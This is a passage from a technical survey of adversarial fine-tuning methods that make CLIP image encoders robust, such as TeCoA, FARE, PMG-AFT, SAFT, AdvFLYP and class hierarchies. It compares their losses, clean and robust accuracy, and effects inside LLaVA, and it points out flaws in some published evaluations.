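2. Take a batch of ImageNet photographs. With the image encoder's weights fixed, attack each photograph with two PGD steps at a radius of 1/255, raising the cross-entropy loss for its correct class.
3. Compute the same loss on the attacked photographs and update the image encoder to lower it.
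4. Continue for ten passes through ImageNet.
5. To test on another dataset, replace the ImageNet text vectors with those of the new classes. Attack the new test pictures and count the correct answers, without any further training.

If z is the attacked photograph, y its class and t_k the text vector of class k, the loss in steps 2 and 3 is

−log( exp(cos(z, t_y)/τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(z, t_k)/τ) )

where cos(z, t_k) is short for the cosine between the image vector of z and t_k. The training problem is therefore the min-max problem of 2017 with text vectors in place of the last layer. The word "contrastive" in the name means that the loss pulls each attacked photograph towards its own class's text and away from the other classes' texts.

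This training takes far less compute than CLIP's original training, which Schlarmann and colleagues put at 32 passes through 400 million images. Ten passes through ImageNet, with two attack steps per update, send about 0.3% as many images through the image encoder. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that later researchers got better results from TeCoA with ten attack steps, two passes through the data and a different optimiser.

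Researchers use text in adversarial training in the hope that robustness will carry over from one class to another. CLIP's text vectors for related things are close together, so an encoder that keeps an attacked photograph of one bird near the right text may also do so for a bird that is not in ImageNet. Adversarial training with class labels alone does not preserve this link between images and language.

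### Results on datasets not used in fine-tuning

Mao and colleagues tested on ImageNet and 15 other datasets. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) modelled *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* on this work and used a similar range of datasets, including CIFAR-10, photographs of pets, cars and food, satellite pictures, and medical images.

Mao and colleagues fine-tuned all the image encoder's weights and also tried visual prompts, which leave the weights unchanged. In the version that Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe, training produces a pattern the same size as the image, which is added to every input, and further values for the transformer's internal list of image patches. The averages in the table come from a copy of the project's code page.

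| Image encoder | Average clean accuracy | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.56% | 6.57% |
| Adversarial training without text | 18.49% | 10.62% |
| TeCoA, visual prompts | 53.00% | 32.00% |
| TeCoA, all weights fine-tuned | 55.97% | 38.18% |

TeCoA with full fine-tuning raised average accuracy under attack by 31.6 points across 16 datasets, consistent with the "over 31 points" in the paper's abstract. The average includes ImageNet, on which the encoder was trained, but even if accuracy under attack had risen by 100 points there, the other 15 datasets would have gained more than 26 points on average. So robustness carried over to classes and kinds of picture that were not part of the adversarial training.

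Using text in training made most of the difference. Adversarial training without it removed nearly three quarters of CLIP's clean accuracy and made the encoder only slightly more robust. Mao and colleagues also found that visual prompts work better than fine-tuning when training uses no text, but worse when it does. A likely reason is that training a visual prompt changes only a small pattern instead of all the weights, which limits both the damage from a bad training signal and the benefit from a good one.

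### Why the radius is smaller

A radius of 1/255 is an eighth of the usual radius for CIFAR-10, perhaps partly because CLIP takes larger images. Changing every value in a CLIP input by 1/255 produces a perturbation with nearly the same l2 norm as changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255. CIFAR-10 images are enlarged before CLIP classifies them, so an attacker who perturbs the enlarged image can change 49 times as many values, even though the image contains no new detail.

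This argument has limits. Enlarging the images did not make Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier easier to fool, and researchers usually test ImageNet networks, whose inputs are about as large as CLIP's, with perturbations of up to 4/255.

The more practical reason for a small radius is that 1/255 is already enough to break the original CLIP, and a larger radius reduces clean accuracy more. Schlarmann and colleagues therefore train encoders at both 2/255 and 4/255. They find that training at 2/255 keeps clean performance closer to the original while still giving some protection against attacks at 4/255. A small radius also suits an attack of only two steps, since the loss is closer to linear within it. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) still uses both settings, training with two steps at 1/255 and with ten steps at 2/255.

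TeCoA's 38.18% is therefore not comparable with the roughly 60% that the best ImageNet networks reach under AutoAttack at 4/255. Those networks resist perturbations four times as large but recognise only the 1,000 classes they were trained on.

### Losing what pretraining gave

Adversarial training lowers a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on the task it was trained for. TeCoA reduces CLIP's ability to handle tasks it wasn't trained for, which is CLIP's main value. The average drop of 8.6 points in clean accuracy is similar to the losses on CIFAR-10, but the drop varies widely between datasets.

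*Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that a TeCoA encoder trained at 4/255 does fairly well on ImageNet. But its accuracy is about 50 points below the original CLIP's on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be hard for ImageNet networks, and about 30 points below on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and places. The original CLIP is unusually accurate on ImageNet-A, which left more room for a drop there. Even so, measuring clean accuracy only on ImageNet would miss most of the loss.

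Schlarmann and colleagues trace the problem to the fixed list of text vectors. TeCoA's loss depends only on how a picture compares with the 1,000 ImageNet prompts, so it does not rise if an update keeps the right ImageNet class ahead but worsens a photograph's match with "a photo of a crowded street". Xing and colleagues add that ImageNet fine-tuning pulls many different pictures towards one sentence, such as "a photo of a dog", whereas CLIP's original training paired each picture with its own caption. Fine-tuning therefore does less to preserve information about the breed, the background or what the dog is doing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe the result as overfitting.

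Some of this loss comes from fine-tuning itself. Xing and colleagues note that changing CLIP's weights makes it less general even when the fine-tuning uses only clean images. Measuring how much of the loss comes from the attacks would require comparing TeCoA with the same fine-tuning on clean ImageNet images.

Overwritten weights cannot fully explain the loss of accuracy either. Visual prompts leave the encoder's weights unchanged, yet they lowered average clean accuracy by 11.6 points, more than full fine-tuning did. Like the fine-tuned weights, the pattern they add to each image was trained on ImageNet's classes. This points to the narrow training objective, which FARE, a 2024 method, changes by removing the class list.

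## From 2024: Robust CLIP encoders without labels, and their accuracy cost

FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without TeCoA's class list and also needs no labels or text encoder. It trains a copy φ of the image encoder and keeps the original, φ₀, frozen for comparison. The loss for a picture x is

L(x) = max over z in the ball of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖₂²

PGD searches for the altered picture z whose new vector is farthest from the original encoder's vector for x. The weight update then reduces the distance between the two vectors. Since x is also in the ball, a low loss means that the clean picture's new vector is close to its old one too.

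TRADES also penalises changes in the output within the ball without using labels, but a network can reduce this penalty to zero by giving every picture the same output. FARE's targets are fixed and differ from picture to picture, so a constant output would have a high loss. FARE therefore needs no separate term for clean accuracy.

### What keeping the vector guarantees

Zero-shot classification depends on the cosine similarities between a picture's vector and the text vectors. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that these cannot change much if the picture's vector does not. For any text vector t,

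|cos(φ(x), t) − cos(φ₀(x), t)| ≤ 2‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖₂ / ‖φ₀(x)‖₂

To see why, let a be the old vector and b the new one. A cosine similarity depends only on direction, so it can change by at most the distance between a/‖a‖ and b/‖b‖. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most the distance from a/‖a‖ to b/‖a‖ plus the distance from b/‖a‖ to b/‖b‖. The first is ‖a − b‖/‖a‖. The second is |‖a‖ − ‖b‖|/‖a‖, which is no larger than the first, so the change is at most 2‖a − b‖/‖a‖.

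The bound holds for every sentence, including prompts nobody considered during training. TeCoA lacks this property. The same argument works with φ(z) in place of φ(x), so a low FARE loss also limits how much an attacker can change the similarities.

In practice the bound is too loose to guarantee many answers. If the original vector has length 10 and "a photo of a cat" leads "a photo of a dog" by 0.03, the bound rules out a change of answer only when the vector moves by less than 0.075, or 0.75% of its length. The theorem gives a good reason to use FARE's loss, but tests are needed to measure how much accuracy remains.

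Cosine similarity also ignores length, so TeCoA could double the length of one picture's vector and halve another's without changing its loss. This doesn't harm zero-shot classification, but many vision-language models, which are language models that also take pictures as input, use the vector with its length. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo receive pictures through CLIP's image encoder, which their developers kept frozen while training the parts that connect it to the language model, so those parts are fitted to the original vectors. FARE preserves both direction and length, so its encoder can replace CLIP's without retraining the language model.

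### Classification at two training radii

Schlarmann and colleagues trained both methods on ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP's image encoder, with ten PGD steps per update and two passes through ImageNet. They estimate that this took about 0.2% as much computation as CLIP's original training. The attack combined two parts of AutoAttack: APGD on the cross-entropy loss and APGD on the targeted DLR loss. The last three columns are averages over 13 datasets other than ImageNet.

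| Encoder | Training radius | ImageNet, clean | Other datasets, clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

At a training radius of 2/255, FARE lost 6.1 points of clean accuracy on the other datasets and TeCoA lost 13.1. However, FARE was also less robust to attacks at 4/255, so from this comparison alone, it could simply have traded robustness for accuracy. FARE trained at 4/255 beat TeCoA trained at 2/255 on both measures, so such a trade-off doesn't fully explain its advantage. It was 1.1 points more accurate on clean images, and more robust by 2.3 points against attacks at 2/255 and 5.4 points at 4/255.

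TeCoA did better than FARE on ImageNet itself, whose labels it used in training. With both encoders trained at 4/255, TeCoA's accuracy under attack at that radius was 44.3% and FARE's was 33.3%.

The loss in clean accuracy also varied widely between datasets. On photographs of cars, clean accuracy fell from 77.9% to 70.5% with FARE at 2/255 and to 50.1% with TeCoA. On EuroSAT's satellite images, it fell from 62.6% to about 26% with either method. FARE preserves the vectors of its training images, here ImageNet photographs, which look very different from satellite images.

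PCAM, a dataset of tissue images in two classes, distorts the robust averages. FARE trained at 4/255 has 50.0% clean accuracy on it, and 50.2% under attack at both radii. An encoder that gives nearly every picture the same answer would produce such figures, because a constant answer is right about half the time and no attack can change it. The robust figure can exceed the clean one only if the two were measured on different pictures, probably because the attack ran on a sample. This result is not useful robustness, but it accounts for nearly all of FARE's 0.5-point lead over TeCoA at 4/255. Without PCAM, FARE averages 31.0% and TeCoA 30.9% at that setting, while FARE keeps its lead at 2/255.

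### The same encoders inside LLaVA

Schlarmann and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and left the rest of the model unchanged. They scored its captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people and can exceed 100. They also scored its answers to questions about photographs from the VQAv2 dataset, as a percentage.

| Encoder and training radius | Captions, clean | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 2/255 | Questions, 4/255 |
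|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

Trained at 2/255, FARE lowered the clean caption score by 5.6, and TeCoA lowered it by 17.1. FARE was also more robust on captions at each training radius. On question answering under attack, the two methods were close, and TeCoA trained at 4/255 was slightly ahead.

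Accuracy fell more on questions about writing in a picture, from 37.1% to 31.9% with FARE at 2/255 and to 24.1% with TeCoA, possibly because reading depends on small details that a robust encoder learns to ignore. The robust encoders also made LLaVA worse at judging whether a named object was in a picture. Its F1 score on this task, which penalizes both missed objects and false alarms, fell from 84.5 to 80.8 with FARE at 2/255 and to 75.9 with TeCoA.

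Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the captions and answers by running APGD for 100 steps several times, each time against a different correct caption or answer. They stopped attacking pictures whose score had already fallen below a threshold, then ran a more precise and compute-intensive version of the attack on the rest. These attacks had full access to the new encoder, so the scores in the table don't depend on the attacker targeting the original encoder by mistake.

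They also tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence of the attacker's choosing, such as advice to sell one's stocks. They used six sentences, 25 pictures for each and 10,000 attack steps per picture. With the original encoder, the attack succeeded on all 150 pictures at radii of both 2/255 and 4/255. It never succeeded with the encoders trained at 4/255. With those trained at 2/255, it never succeeded at an attack radius of 2/255, but at 4/255 it succeeded on three pictures with FARE and five with TeCoA. The attack was much less successful with only 500 steps.

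This is strong evidence of robustness to one kind of attack, but an attacker who only wants any wrong caption has an easier task. At 4/255, the best encoder's caption score fell from 102.4 to 40.9.

A third test altered pictures to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. With the original encoder, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 requests when the picture was unaltered and 24 when it was altered by up to 16/255. With FARE, it complied with 13 and 15, and with 23 when the limit was raised to 64/255. Schlarmann and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness.

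### A comparison under one training budget

In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared FARE and TeCoA with several later methods, including PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR, both from 2024, and their own new method, SAFT, here in the version called SAFT-M. All used the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder and one pass through ImageNet. The attack was PGD with 100 steps at 1/255.

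| Encoder | Clean | Under attack, as published | Under attack, without ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.5% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| TeCoA | 53.6% | 31.3% | 31.5% |
| FARE | 58.3% | 30.9% | 31.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 55.0% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| TGA-ZSR | 62.4% | 29.0% | 28.9% |
| SAFT-M | 63.7% | 31.7% | 31.7% |

The published averages are meant to cover 15 datasets not used in training. The clean averages do, but for the first five encoders the robust averages match the individual results only if ImageNet is included as a sixteenth dataset. The last column gives the robust average over the 15 datasets alone. Excluding ImageNet makes little difference. FARE and TeCoA remain almost equally robust, and FARE is 4.7 points more accurate on clean images.

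Zhang and colleagues describe the encoder in the CLIP row as fine-tuned on clean data, so comparing it with TeCoA separates the effect of the attacks from that of fine-tuning. TeCoA's clean accuracy is 9 points lower, so most of its loss comes from training on attacked pictures. Xing and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning does little harm. The original CLIP averaged 62.0% over 14 datasets, compared with 60.5% after fine-tuning on 100,000 clean ImageNet pictures and 62.1% after fine-tuning on 100,000 clean web pictures with their captions.

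Fine-tuning does more harm when the training set is narrow. Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison using Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, as the training set. The encoder fine-tuned on clean pictures averaged 52.7% accuracy on the other datasets, compared with 58.7% for FARE, which stayed close to the original vectors even though it trained on attacked pictures. But FARE was much less robust than TeCoA, with 17.9% accuracy under attack compared with 26.0%.

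These comparisons hold only within one paper. Three papers from 2026 each report the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a ViT-B/32 encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet with FARE and attacked with PGD at 1/255. The figures are 65.0%, 37.1% and 21.4%. The lowest comes from the attack with the fewest steps, so attack strength cannot explain the spread. The training runs must have differed a good deal, and a new method can look better simply because its inventors trained FARE badly.

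### Staying close to the original model while using labels

PMG-AFT, a 2024 method by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, adds two Kullback–Leibler divergence penalties to TeCoA's loss. The first compares the class probabilities that the new encoder and the original CLIP give for the same attacked image. The second, as in TRADES, compares the new encoder's probabilities for the attacked and clean versions of the image.

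The new encoder is trained to match the original CLIP's outputs on attacked images. Attacks easily fool the original, but training computes them against the new encoder, and a perturbation made for one network often works less well on another. The original's outputs on these images are therefore probably still informative.

TGA-ZSR uses the text vector of the correct class to compute an attention map, which shows the parts of a picture that matter for that class. It trains the new encoder to keep its attention maps close to those of the original CLIP.

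Xing and colleagues trained these methods again and tested them on 14 datasets at 1/255, together with their own method, AdvFLYP.

| Encoder | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 33.8% | 32.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 35.9% | 33.9% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.3% | 37.9% | 0.1% |
| AdvFLYP, basic | 54.3% | 36.0% | 34.9% |
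| AdvFLYP, with penalties | 55.8% | 39.2% | 37.7% |

PMG-AFT improved on TeCoA by 2.9 points on clean images and 1.7 points under AutoAttack. The other methods also lost only one or two points when AutoAttack replaced PGD, as is usual for plain adversarial training.

TGA-ZSR's accuracy fell from 37.9% to almost zero, no better than the undefended CLIP's. Gradient masking would explain this drop. Xing and colleagues suggest that TGA-ZSR may have overfitted to the training radius, because it also did poorly at larger radii, but overfitting to that radius cannot explain a collapse at 1/255, the radius used in training.

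But Zhang and colleagues measured 28.9% accuracy under AutoAttack for a TGA-ZSR encoder they trained on Tiny-ImageNet. Perhaps one training run produced gradient masking and the other did not, as happened with TRADES when only the random seed changed. One of the two tests could also be faulty. Until someone finds out which explanation is right, TGA-ZSR's results under PGD alone are poor evidence of robustness.

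This matters for SAFT too, because it uses TGA-ZSR's loss by default. SAFT-M's 63.7% clean accuracy is slightly higher than that of the encoder fine-tuned on clean images, which would mean robustness without any loss of clean accuracy. The published results for those ImageNet-trained encoders cover only PGD attacks.

### Richer descriptions of each class

SAFT starts from a weakness in how TeCoA attacks its training images. Each attack is designed to reduce an image's similarity to one sentence, such as "a photo of a platypus". Zhang and colleagues made such attacks on images of six kinds of animal and compared the attacked images with longer descriptions written by a language model. The attacks always lowered the similarity to the original sentence, but lowered the similarity to the descriptions in only 64.8% of cases.

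SAFT therefore attacks the average similarity to several descriptions, and then trains the encoder to restore it:

1. A language model writes descriptions of each class, for instance in answer to "What does a platypus look like?" SAFT-M also shows the model some example pictures.
2. CLIP's text encoder compares each description with the class name, and only the five closest remain. This removes false descriptions, such as one of a dog with wings.
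3. A two-step PGD attack lowers the picture's average cosine similarity to the five descriptions.
4. The weight update raises that average for the attacked picture.

After training on Tiny-ImageNet, the text-only version, SAFT-L, beat TGA-ZSR by 3.9 points under PGD but by only 1.2 under AutoAttack. Its average robust accuracy on four datasets was 45.4% with four descriptions, 53.2% with five and 48.6% with six. There is no obvious reason for a peak at five, and the researchers chose that number using results on datasets that also appear in the main comparison. Some of the gain may therefore come from picking the best of ten noisy results.

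A test with the larger ViT-L/14 encoder has a more visible fault. On three datasets, SAFT-L's accuracy under attack is identical to its clean accuracy to two decimal places (95.64% on STL-10, 86.64% on pets and 66.24% on flowers). It would be extraordinary for the attack never to succeed. The printed robust average is 53.5%, but the printed robust entries average 55.7%. The clean entries match their average, so somebody probably copied three clean figures into the robust row after computing the correct robust average. If so, SAFT-L's ten-point lead over FARE in that test still stands.

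### Captions from the web

In 2026, Xing and colleagues proposed AdvFLYP, which fine-tunes CLIP the way it was originally trained. They trained on one million captioned pictures from LAION-400M, a public collection gathered from the web, in batches of 256. The attack changes all the pictures in a batch together to raise CLIP's contrastive loss, so that each picture matches its own caption less well than the other captions. The weight update then lowers the same loss. The text encoder stays frozen. Training it as well lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.7% to 33.9%.

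Web captions are often inaccurate, and attacks based on them can move a picture's vector a long way, so Xing and colleagues added two kinds of penalty. The first acts on the matching probabilities, much as in PMG-AFT. The second acts on the vectors, scaled to length 1. It penalises the distance from the new encoder's vector for the attacked picture to its vector for the clean picture, and to the original encoder's vector for the attacked picture.

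| Training loss | Clean | AutoAttack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss only | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| With the penalty on probabilities | 53.9% | 37.4% |
| With the penalty on vectors | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| With both | 55.8% | 37.7% |

The penalty on vectors raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points and left robustness unchanged. The same penalty raised TeCoA's clean accuracy by only about one point. FARE, whose loss is entirely a distance between vectors, likewise has the highest clean accuracy of the robust encoders in this comparison. The penalty on probabilities raised robustness instead.

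Training also reduced the angle by which attacks turned the vectors. In a sample of 256 ImageNet pictures, attacks turned the original CLIP's vectors by about 34 degrees on average. They turned AdvFLYP's by 7 degrees without the penalties and by less than 6 with them.

Most of AdvFLYP's lead over PMG-AFT was available without any pictures from the web. Xing and colleagues also had a vision-language model write a caption for every ImageNet picture and trained on those captions with both penalties. This reached 36.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 33.9% for PMG-AFT and 37.7% for AdvFLYP. Using the contrastive loss with ordinary class prompts gave slightly lower accuracy than TeCoA, so the benefit seems to come mainly from giving each picture its own description.

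AdvFLYP did not restore CLIP's accuracy on the hardest pictures either. On ImageNet-A, the original CLIP had 29.7% clean accuracy, PMG-AFT 12.3% and AdvFLYP 13.3%. On ObjectNet the figures were 33.3%, 21.5% and 22.4%. Robustness and clean accuracy both kept rising as the researchers added web pictures to the training set, so a larger set might narrow these gaps.

### Class hierarchies

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, use the fact that classes belong to broader classes. A kit fox, for example, is also a fox, a canine and a carnivore. They found that encoders trained with TeCoA, PMG-AFT or FARE resist attacks on the broader classes poorly, and that altering a picture to change the predicted broader class often changes the predicted specific class too.

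Their training attack therefore raises a weighted sum of losses, one for each level of the hierarchy:

total loss = Σ (1 − l/(L + 1)) × loss at level l

Level 0 contains the specific classes, and L is 5. The weights fall from 1 for kit fox to one sixth at the broadest level. Since no single photograph shows carnivores in general, the method averages the vectors of all pictures in a batch that belong to a broad class and compares the average with the class's text. It perturbs the text vectors slightly as well as the pictures.

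The method places all these vectors in hyperbolic space, in which distances grow very quickly towards the edge. Broad classes lie near the centre of a ball and specific ones near its edge. In a ball of radius 1, the distance between two points at right angles, each at distance η from the centre, is

arcosh(1 + 4η²/(1 − η²)²)

where arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. This distance is 1.7 for η = 0.5 and 5.2 for η = 0.9, and it grows without limit as η approaches 1. Ordinary straight-line distances would be 0.7 and 1.3. A tree has more and more branches at each level, so it fits well in such a space. Dong and colleagues argue that the resulting range of margins between classes, small for broad classes and large for specific ones, makes the training attacks more general. However, a large margin between vectors does not show that an attacker needs a large change in the pixels, so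 the theorem about margins cannot establish robustness by itself.

Their results at 1/255 are the best in their comparison. The averages cover 15 datasets, this time including ImageNet, and the PGD attack used 20 steps.

| Encoder | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.9% | 7.2% | not given |
| TeCoA | 52.6% | 38.9% | 37.6% |
| FARE | 59.7% | 37.9% | 37.2% |
| Class hierarchy | 62.1% | 44.3% | 42.7% |

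The hierarchy lost 2.8 points of clean accuracy, about half of FARE's loss, and was more robust. Using five different hierarchies at once raised clean accuracy further, to 62.5%, and accuracy under PGD to 45.4%. A 2025 method called AoS came close to the single hierarchy, with 61.7% clean accuracy and 43.9% under PGD.

Most of this advantage disappears at larger radii. When Dong and colleagues trained and attacked the encoders at 4/255, clean accuracy was 37.7% with TeCoA, 38.0% with FARE and 38.8% with the hierarchy. Across the 15 datasets, every method lost more than a quarter of the pictures that CLIP had classified correctly. Accuracy under AutoAttack was between 13.0% and 14.7%. For this encoder, clean accuracy depends far more on the radius than on the method.

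Encoder size may also matter. Schlarmann and colleagues' larger encoder lost 12 points of clean accuracy with FARE at 4/255, while Dong and colleagues' smaller one lost 27. The two groups used different datasets and training settings, so size can explain only part of the difference.

### Attacks on the text, and training from scratch

Schlarmann and colleagues point out that replacing the image encoder does not protect against altered text. This may matter when users supply the text, as in image search, but not when the defender writes the prompts for a classifier.

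Dong and colleagues tested several encoders with BERT-Attack, which swaps words for similar ones. Accuracy was 35.8% with FARE, 36.2% with TeCoA and 41.8% with the hierarchy, which also trains the last layer of the text encoder. When both picture and text were attacked, accuracy fell to 24.9%, 25.1% and 31.1%, respectively. Part of the hierarchy's lead probably comes from its training on perturbed text vectors, but the comparison does not separate this from its other changes.

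All these methods repair an encoder that has already learned to use fragile patterns. *Double Visual Defense* instead uses adversarial training from the start of pretraining, which takes more computation. Adding even a two-step attack to every update of CLIP's original training would triple the number of passes through the image encoder, whereas FARE adds about 0.2% to the original computation. A fair comparison would have to account for this extra computation and the much larger set of pictures, since both could improve an encoder even if the training loss were the same.

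### Defences that leave the weights alone

Some researchers have tried to avoid the loss of clean accuracy by leaving CLIP's weights unchanged and applying a defense to each image at test time. In 2025, Xing, Zhao and Sebe proposed test-time counterattacks, in which the defender perturbs the image again to counteract the attacker's perturbation. Other methods adjust the prompts for each image or clean up its embedding before classification. A user can switch off any of these defenses.

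Defenses that treat images at test time can still reduce accuracy on clean images, because the defender doesn't know which images an attacker has altered and so treats them all. They also require extra computation for every image, while a fine-tuned encoder takes no more computation to run than the original.

The larger problem is testing these defences. An attack on the CLIP encoder alone tests only whether the treatment can repair pictures made by an attacker who did not expect it. An adaptive attack would have to target the encoder and the treatment together. RobustBench does not rank defences that solve an optimisation problem for each picture, so researchers have to design adaptive attacks themselves.

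A fine-tuned encoder is easier to test than a test-time defence. It is an ordinary network with fixed weights, so a white-box attack on it covers the whole defence, and AutoAttack is a reasonable standard. FARE, TeCoA, PMG-AFT, AdvFLYP and the class-hierarchy method have all kept most of their measured robustness under AutoAttack or its main components. A test-time defence would need to be tested with an attack designed for it before its scores could be compared with theirs.
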